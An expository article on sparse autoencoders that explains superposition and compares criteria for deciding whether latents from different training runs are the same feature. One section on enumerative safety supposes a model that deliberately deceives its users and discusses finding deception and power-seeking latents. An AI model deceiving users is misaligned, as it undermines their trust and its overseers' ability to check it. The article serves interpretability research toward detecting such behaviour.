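# Counting and Comparing Learned Features in Neural Networks Without Interpreting Them

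## What is a learned feature, and why count them?

A learned feature is a unit that a neural network represents or computes with, and that arose in training rather than by design. Features are the basic objects of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. A language model may have a feature for Arabic script or for DNA sequences. Researchers can't observe features directly, so they infer them from the network's internal activity, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The tool's settings affect how many features it finds, which makes it hard to count features or to decide whether two networks have the same ones.

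### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of n numbers is also a point in an n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the n numbers. Some directions seem to carry meaning. In word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from results like this one. In this account, a network represents each feature as its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature.

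A feature does not always have its own neuron, that is, its own entry in the list of n numbers. Some neurons in vision networks respond to only one thing, such as curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call this kind of neuron polysemantic.

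Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions to store more features, but the features then interfere with one another. When one feature is active, others whose directions partly align with it appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

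Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to write down. Its input x is a list of features, each of them zero with a set probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. With five dense features and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

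The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but at a fixed sparsity the number of features in the toy network can grow only in proportion to its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues take this limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. The limit rises steeply as features become rarer. They also thought it very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

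Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Superposition is a claim about the whole activation space, as the forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a network with no more features than neurons could still represent the features at an angle to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to a mixture. Bricken and colleagues give a sharper example, in which a polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss than a monosemantic one without any superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and each of four equally common features, which never occur together, calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of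 the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a network holds its features in superposition, recovering them means finding more directions than there are dimensions, using only the activation vectors. Neuroscientists and computer scientists had worked on this problem for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning, a history that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method from this family, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model itself cannot access.

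An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, much wider than the activation vector, that learns to reproduce the vector at its output while few of its hidden units are active. The hidden units are its latents. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an activation vector x goes through an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each row of W_e is the encoder vector of one latent, and it determines when that latent is active and how strongly. The list f holds the resulting activations. Each column of W_d is a decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. The b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises this loss, averaged over a large set X of activation vectors:

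$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity term is the sum of the activations in f multiplied by λ, which the experimenter sets; a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder vector at length one, since otherwise training could reduce the sparsity term without making fewer latents active, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors.

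Later SAEs often replace the ReLU in the encoder. The usual options are:

- ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero;
- TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the others to zero;
- JumpReLU, which keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold θ, and otherwise sets it to zero.

With TopK, the experimenter fixes the number of active latents in advance, while JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examines this difference. The sparsity term in the JumpReLU SAEs of *Jumping Ahead* (2024) is also different, because it counts the active latents instead of summing their activations. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), all three functions balance staying close to the incoming values against a penalty for activity, and they differ only in the penalty.

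For example, take an SAE with three latents on a two-dimensional activation space, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and all offsets set to zero. The activation vector (3, 4) has more than one exact reconstruction, such as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or 5 times (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction error is zero for both, but the sparsity term is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower when the encoder activates only the third latent. The encoder vectors (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) do this, because their dot products with (3, 4) are −1, −2 and 5, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero.

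For the input (2, 0), which is twice the decoder vector (1, 0), the encoder gives 2, −4 and 1.2. The 1.2 is positive because (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as (1, 0). ReLU therefore keeps it, and this interference makes the reconstruction (2.72, 0.96) instead of (2, 0). Either a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 or TopK with k = 1 would remove the 1.2 and leave the 2 unchanged.

Even here, the number of features is uncertain. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also have reconstructed (3, 4) perfectly, so perfect reconstruction does not show whether there is a feature along (0.6, 0.8) or two features that sometimes occur together in the ratio 3 to 4. The sparsity penalty and the choice to allow three latents determined the count.

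### Three uses of the word "feature"

Much of the confusion about counting features arises because the literature uses the word "feature" for different objects. A feature can be a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Elhage and colleagues start with this sense and find it surprisingly hard to define. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". But restricting features to properties that people understand would exclude any that a protein-folding network may have learned and chemists have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues settle on loosely defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

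Other authors use "feature" for something inside the model. Bricken and colleagues introduce features as directions in activation space. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature more generally as any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. "Feature" can also mean an entry in a dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this usage and calls a unit in the SAE's wide layer a feature. A single work can mix these usages. Bricken and colleagues, for example, also call the SAE's hidden activations "learned features" and write of "true features" that a larger dictionary might reveal.

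The choice matters because each sense of "feature" gives a different number. An input has as many properties as one cares to define, and a network presumably represents a limited share of them. The experimenter chooses how many entries a dictionary has, whereas the network's architecture fixes how many neurons it has. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats each dictionary entry as only a candidate unit.

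From here on, *feature* means a unit that the network is hypothesised to represent or compute with. Philosophers and researchers dispute whether one can pick out such a unit without saying what it means. A *latent* is one hidden unit of an SAE, with its encoder vector, decoder vector and activations, and is a candidate for a feature. The *dictionary* is the set of decoder vectors of one SAE, and the dictionary size is the number of vectors in it. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes much the same distinction between a latent and a feature of the data. Usage elsewhere is looser. For example, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for the whole list f.

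### The hope of a complete list

Early interest in counting features came from concerns about safety. Testing a model on many inputs cannot assure someone that it will never deliberately deceive its users, because testing misses the inputs that nobody thought of. Elhage and colleagues proposed listing every feature in the model and checking claims against the whole list. They compared this to having a "universal quantifier" over the units of computation, because it would allow statements about all features, including statements that something does not exist in the network. The approach later became known as enumerative safety (*Securing the Future of GenAI*, 2024).

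A note in *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that the goal should be to prove that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Proving that a model has no deception feature at all is not quite the right goal, because we should expect even a harmless model to have one. It has to represent the unpleasant parts of the world, if only to follow a story about a liar. If anything, this makes a complete list of features more important, since a single deception feature missing from the list could be the one in the circuit.

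Listing the features of a network without superposition would take little work, because one could go through the neurons. With superposition, Elhage and colleagues write, it is "no longer easy to know how many features you have to enumerate".

Bricken and colleagues made a serious attempt a year later, on a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with a single layer. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons and trained SAEs with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. Many latents were far more specific than neurons. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active, and no single neuron corresponded to that latent. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vectors, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. This check was necessary because an SAE's loss depends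 only on activations, so a latent could in principle capture a pattern in the data that the network never uses.

It was unclear whether a list of features could ever be complete. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. Later work calls this a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible features. But larger dictionaries kept producing new and rarer latents, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the search for a correct number of features "may not be well-posed". They were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

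The method did scale to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, in which researchers found latents related to deception, power seeking and unsafe code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports these latents, acknowledges that the work does not show any of them to be useful for safety. Finding latents with alarming names is also far from listing all of a model's features. Joshi and colleagues object that an SAE gives a sparse basis for the activations but has not been shown to give the only one. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still include among the field's difficulties latents that duplicate each other and latents that change when training restarts from different random weights.

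Comparing models also requires a common unit, whether or not features turn out to help with safety. Latent 100 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 100 in another, because the order is arbitrary, and the activation spaces of two separately trained networks share no axes. If the same features recurred across networks, lessons from one network would carry over to the next. Bricken and colleagues thought that recurrence would also be some evidence that features are real, or at least reproducible.

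Much of this can be measured without knowing what a latent stands for, such as Arabic script. Researchers can compare decoder vectors within one activation space. Across networks, they can run the same texts through both and compare when latents are active, or remove a latent and record how the predictions change. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, pushing the model's activations along a latent's decoder direction. To get a count from these measurements, researchers must decide how similar two latents have to be to count as one.

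## When do two latents count as the same feature?

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first consider a shuffled SAE. Moving every latent to a new position, while keeping its encoder and decoder vectors together, doesn't change the function the SAE computes. Each latent has an exact counterpart in the shuffled copy, and every reasonable criterion will pair the two. When two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network from different seeds, which fix their random starting weights, their latents usually have only approximate counterparts, and for these the criteria can disagree.

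Below, d and w are the decoder and encoder vectors of a latent, f(t) is its activation on token t, and a prime marks the second SAE.

### Directions

The most common criterion is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors:

$$c = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two latents' decoder vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Computing it requires only the weights. It also ignores length, which is an advantage because, in a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's decoder vector and halving its encoder vector and offset leaves the output unchanged. *Aligned Training* (2026) lists this freedom to rescale among the sources of mismatch between seeds.

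Some papers, such as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), use the absolute value of the cosine. This counts opposite vectors as a match, which is odd when activations are never negative, because one latent then adds what the other subtracts.

The decoder cosine ignores when a latent is active. The cosine of the encoder vectors w and w′ partly captures this, but it leaves out the offset, so two latents with the same encoder vector may still be active on very different numbers of tokens. An encoder vector also depends on the rest of the dictionary. The three-latent SAE in the previous section had a latent with decoder vector (0, 1) and encoder vector (−2, 1). An SAE with only the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can use (0, 1) as both the encoder and decoder vector of its second latent. The decoder cosine of these two latents is 1, but their encoder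 cosine is only 0.45. The −2 switches the latent off when the third latent, (0.6, 0.8), represents the input instead.

### Activations

To compare activations, researchers run the same inputs through both SAEs and compute the correlation:

$$\mathrm{corr}(f, f') = \frac{\sum_t (f(t)-\bar f)(f'(t)-\bar f')}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f(t)-\bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (f'(t)-\bar f')^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages over the inputs. For the two latents with decoder vector (0, 1), three inputs are enough to produce a complete disagreement between this criterion and the decoder cosine:

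| Input | Activation in the two-latent SAE | Activation in the three-latent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | 0 |

The correlation is exactly 0, although the decoder vectors are identical. Without the input (3, 4), it would be 1, so a correlation depends on the inputs chosen.

Two latents can also have perfectly correlated activations even if their decoder vectors are at right angles. This can happen when the latents represent different properties of the text that always occur together. Correlation also doesn't measure overall strength, because doubling all of a latent's activations leaves the correlation unchanged.

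Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, objects that cosine-based evaluations conflate two claims, one about a decoder vector's direction and one about the encoder's behaviour. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, score the two separately. In one of their tests on artificial data, a ReLU SAE's decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.983 with the true directions, but its activations had an average correlation of only 0.833 with the true activations. When they kept the decoder and optimised the activations for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. Two SAEs may therefore have nearly the same directions but different activations on the same inputs, just because a one-step encoder estimates the activations badly.

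A correlation compares activations token by token. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead represents each latent as a distribution of points in a shared reference space, with the points weighted by the latent's activations. The distance between two latents is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other. Computing it does not require interpreting the latents.

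### Effects

Two latents might also count as the same if removing either one has the same effect on the network. To remove a latent, one subtracts its contribution f(t)d from the activation vector of every token and runs the later layers on what remains. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, does this in two vision encoders, networks that turn an image into one vector per patch. If δ is the change in the output after removing the first latent and δ′ the change after removing the second, the output error is

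$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. Li accepts a pair if ε is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half its size would only just qualify.

One can compute the same error at the layer itself, before the later layers run, by putting the two contributions in place of δ and δ′. If the decoder vectors have length one, expanding the square gives

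$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert f'(t)d' - f(t)d\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert f(t)d\rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations (the correlation formula without subtracting the averages), and r is the norm of the second list divided by that of the first. The error is small only if all three are close to 1. In the example above, c is 1 and ρ is 0.45. The error is 0.8 if the latent of the two-latent SAE comes first and 4 if it comes second, so this criterion is not symmetric.

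Li separated direction from activity in real SAEs by copying each SAE and moving the encoder vectors and their offsets to other latents, while leaving every decoder vector in place. All 640 sampled latents had a decoder cosine of 1 with their counterparts in the copy, but no pair had matching effects.

The disagreement is smaller for separately trained SAEs, but still large. At layer 6 of the vision encoder DINOv2, 208 of the 512 sampled pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7 failed the output test. In the three main settings, every pair that passed the test had both cosines above 0.7.

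The error at the layer predicted the result of the output test much better than a rule based on the two cosines. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, against 57 to 86 for the cosine rule. Li added the layer error only after seeing the main results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but its advantage held up on a second sample of latents. It still can't fully replace the output test, because one pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. The disagreement persisted on fresh images, so the later layers must have enlarged an initially small difference.

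One latent may correspond to several in the other SAE, in which case removing any one of them could not reproduce its effect. Li tested this by fitting the first latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions. Successes rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favourable setting, so the splitting of one latent into several explains few of the failures there.

Researchers can also substitute one latent for another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes stitching, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably already had a latent for the same thing, which the stitched SAE now adds twice, so the next step is to remove the old latent. Stitching measures how well a layer is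 reconstructed, while Li's test measures the network's output.

Equal effects do not imply equal mechanisms. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the output of GPT-2 instead of the activations at one layer. SAEs trained from two different seeds produced similar outputs with quite different decoder vectors, and they changed the activations in later layers much more than ordinary SAEs did. This result concerns whole dictionaries, but the same caution applies to single latents. Comparing effects is also uninformative for latents that have almost no effect, so Li excludes them in advance.

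### Connections to the rest of the network

The effect of a latent depends on the weights that read its contribution, so one can also compare latents by their connections. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply what a latent reads (its encoder vector) and what it writes (its decoder vector) by the network's own weights:

$$\ell_E = w\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_U = \mathrm{Norm}(d)\,W_U$$

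W_E contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and W_U turns the network's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. Norm is the rescaling that the network applies before W_U. The list ℓ_E shows which input tokens tend to activate the latent, and ℓ_U shows which next tokens it makes more likely. Two similar products use the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads. They show how the latent changes which other positions a token position attends to and how much attention it receives from them.

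Liu and Deng use these lists to describe individual latents, but the cosine between two latents' lists would also serve as a test of whether they are the same feature. Within one activation space, it would add information beyond the decoder cosine mainly when the two decoder vectors differ in directions that don't affect the later weights' output. It could also compare latents from different networks with the same vocabulary, because ℓ_U has one entry per token regardless of the activation space.

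Whether the lists are informative depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found many early latents whose ℓ_E picked out a coherent group of tokens, and hardly any whose ℓ_U did. Towards the last layer, the pattern reversed. In two Gemma 2 models, ℓ_U picked out a coherent group for only about a quarter of latents on average, using cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection. Comparing latents by their predicted tokens would therefore give little information about most of them.

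For latents that did pass, removal confirmed the prediction. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing the latent changed the predicted token's score more than removing a control latent of the same size did. Liu and Deng point out that removal can test only what a latent writes, so ℓ_E lacks this support. None of the lists accounts for which inputs actually occur or for the more complicated routes through later layers.

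### Pairing two dictionaries

A similarity score for two latents does not yet say which latent in one dictionary belongs with which in the other. Suppose that dictionary A has two latents, dictionary B has two, and the decoder cosines are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent in A its most similar latent in B. Here, both A1 and A2 are matched to B1, and B2 is left unmatched. One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, while the other pairing reaches only 1.10. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. Taking the closest pair first would produce the worse pairing, because it would join A1 to B1 and leave A2 with B2, at a similarity of 0.20.

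Nearest-neighbour matching can overstate agreement, since many latents in one dictionary may share a single neighbour in the other. One-to-one matching can understate agreement when the pairing with the highest total cosine excludes a strong match. If the cosine of A1 and B2 were changed to 0.60 and that of A2 and B1 to 0.65, pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 would still give the highest total, 1.25. But neither pair would reach 0.7, and the pairing would exclude a match at 0.90.

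The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching has made little difference so far. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle, but found that it pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour anyway and that the fraction of shared latents hardly changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses nearest neighbours because this takes much less computation and gives a score for each latent. Repeating the matching one-to-one gave nearly the same set of matched latents, with an overlap (intersection size divided by union size) of 0.978.

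Studies define a shared latent differently, which affects their results. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Gerasimov and colleagues require only a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is easier to satisfy. Others report the average of each latent's best cosine similarity, without a threshold. An average of 0.6 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match, or that 60% have a perfect match and the rest have none.

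### The threshold of 0.7

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two vectors the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives this threshold some empirical support. In its stitching experiments on GPT-2, inserting latents whose best cosine with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while inserting those above 0.7 tended to worsen it. Gerasimov and colleagues took their 0.7 threshold from that paper. But the same exploratory stitching analysis led to a threshold of 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2, so 0.7 does not suit every model.

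Another reason for Paulo and Belrose to put the threshold in this region is that the cosines of their matched pairs form two groups, one high and one low. A cut between two groups is less arbitrary than a cut through a smooth distribution. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, a smaller fraction of latents reappeared in almost every run, but the ranking of SAE types stayed the same. Comparisons between types therefore depend less on the threshold than any single percentage does.

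A decoder cosine of 0.7 is much too low for equality of effect. Even with perfectly proportional activations and the best possible ratio r, the formula for the error at the layer gives 1 − c², where c is the decoder cosine. At a cosine of 0.7 the error is 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25, and no pair with a decoder cosine below 0.87 can meet the limit. The rule that Li fitted to predict the result of the output test from the two cosines required a decoder cosine of 0.96.

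### Agreement by chance

A large dictionary contains so many vectors that some will be fairly close to any given direction by accident. In n dimensions, the cosine of a fixed vector with a random one has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The best cosine with m random vectors is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For 32,768 vectors this gives 0.16, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.15. A threshold of 0.7 is far above that. Chance produces higher cosines in smaller spaces. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an average best cosine of 0.73 between seeds for a 128-dimensional transformer trained on arithmetic. This is 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries, which is therefore about 0.30.

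Evenly spread random vectors are a lenient standard because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and decoder vectors follow those directions, which makes accidental agreement more likely. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of decoder vectors in GPT-2, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills. It was about 80% of the available dimensions for latents that reappeared in almost every run, and 59% to 65% for latents that reappeared in almost none. If all 32,768 random vectors lay in 460 dimensions (60% of 768), the best cosine would rise from 0.15 to about 0.19. To reach 0.7 by chance, they would have to lie in only about 25 dimensions. So the lower effective rank can't explain cosines above 0.7, though it does matter for lower thresholds and for averages. Clustering of decoder vectors within those dimensions would raise the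 chance level further, and effective rank doesn't fully capture it.

A better baseline keeps the uneven spread of the real activations and removes all other structure. Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations (the same variances and correlations between dimensions). Across two settings with 2,560 pairs each, only one pair passed the output test. This result applies to the test of effects and does not carry over to other similarity scores. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends a separate random baseline for every similarity score. It reports cases in which decoder cosines were still within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction had apparently stopped improving.

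### Why a threshold does not define sameness

If A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Similarity above a threshold does not have this property. For example, if three unit vectors lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.71, just above a threshold of 0.7, but the outer two have a cosine of 0.

The number of features among these three vectors can depend on the order in which they are processed. A common way to remove duplicates is to go through the vectors one by one and keep each only if its cosine with every vector already kept is below 0.7. Starting with the vector at 0 degrees, this procedure keeps it, drops the one at 45 degrees and keeps the one at 90, which leaves two features. Starting with the vector at 45 degrees, it drops the other two, which leaves one.

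Gerasimov and colleagues use this procedure to pool latents from many SAEs, processing the SAEs in a fixed order, which makes the result repeatable. A different order could give a pool of a different size. The stitching method doesn't depend on order because it groups all latents connected by a chain of sufficiently similar pairs. But a chain can put very different latents in the same group. If vectors 45 degrees apart count as similar enough, five vectors at 45-degree steps form one group that contains a direction and its opposite.

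A stricter threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If latents A and B have a cosine of at least 0.92, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a cosine of about 0.7 or more. But the first and last latents in a long enough chain can still have any cosine. The problem would disappear only if latents fell into tight, well-separated clusters. Any threshold in the gap between clusters would then give the same count.

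## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

SAEs trained on the same network's activations can learn different latents when they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose found in January 2025 that most latents in one run had no close counterpart in another. If the activations alone determined the latents, both runs would have learned the same ones in a different order. Later studies report both higher and lower agreement between runs, partly because they measure it differently.

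### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used activations from the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, over 8 billion tokens of the model's training text. Every SAE received the same data in the same order, and only the seed changed. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict standard, the first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

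In Llama 3 8B, which is about fifty times larger than Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. The dictionary was also larger, so the model's size may not explain the lower figure. On Pythia-160M alone, the overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. The version of the paper published in 2026 has the same figures as the first.

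Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine, and about 35% of latents still occurred in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match in the other eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the counts of unmatched latents better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart, however many SAEs were trained, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

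Rarity explains part of the difference. The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and the least frequently active tended to have none. But many latents without a counterpart were active more often than latents that recurred in every run.

Some unmatched latents are more than noise, if their meaning counts as evidence. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then guess, from the description, which texts would activate it. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One of them was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The guesses for it were right 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can evidently miss latents that people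 would find meaningful.

Braun et al. and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* had earlier reported more encouraging results, with over 90% of latents recurring between seeds on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. In their own comparison on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs even at similar sparsity, which supports this explanation. The loss of any SAE has many local minima, and the seed affects which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose suspect that TopK makes this worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push a latent out of the top k and drop its activation from a sizeable value to zero.

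They also considered absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its role. They doubt it is the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because absorption increases with longer training while the disagreement decreases.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Since latents differ so much, a single percentage for a pair of SAEs hides a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimated the stability of each latent, meaning the probability that it reappears in an independently trained dictionary. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. The activations came from the residual stream at layer 7, the running total to which each layer of the network adds its output. As in the earlier study, the runs differed only in their starting weights. For latent i of one SAE, the estimate is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar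 decoder vector:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The average over latents was about 0.75, and the values clustered near 1, with a smaller group near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Their paper gives slightly different figures in two places for what seems to be the same setting, with 52% or 45% of latents stable and 10% or 8% unstable. Either way, more than a third of the latents are neither stable nor unstable.

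An average of 0.75 means that a second run contains a counterpart for about 75% of the latents in the first. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% is compatible with this, because they also required the encoder vectors to match. The two figures also come from SAEs that differ in model, place in the network, dictionary size and training text.

One of the other settings allows a closer comparison, because Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable, meaning that each reappeared in at least 95% of runs, so the average reappearance must have been at least 54%. This is still well above 42%, so the choice of model and dictionary size can't explain the whole gap. The looser criterion probably explains much of the rest, though the SAEs were also trained on different activations. Studies can also differ in which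 latents they count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, for example, treats a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1.

The comparison of SAE types on GPT-2 agrees with the earlier finding about ReLU. In the table below, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

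| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable, but they reconstruct worse at the same sparsity. With 91 active latents, a ReLU SAE explains slightly less variance than a TopK SAE with 32. JumpReLU SAEs lose less reconstruction quality. At an explained variance of 0.902, a JumpReLU SAE has about a third as many unstable latents as a TopK SAE, but uses 93 active latents instead of 80.

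The effect of dictionary size varied in these experiments. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Under the looser criterion, Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale therefore holds only for some models and layers.

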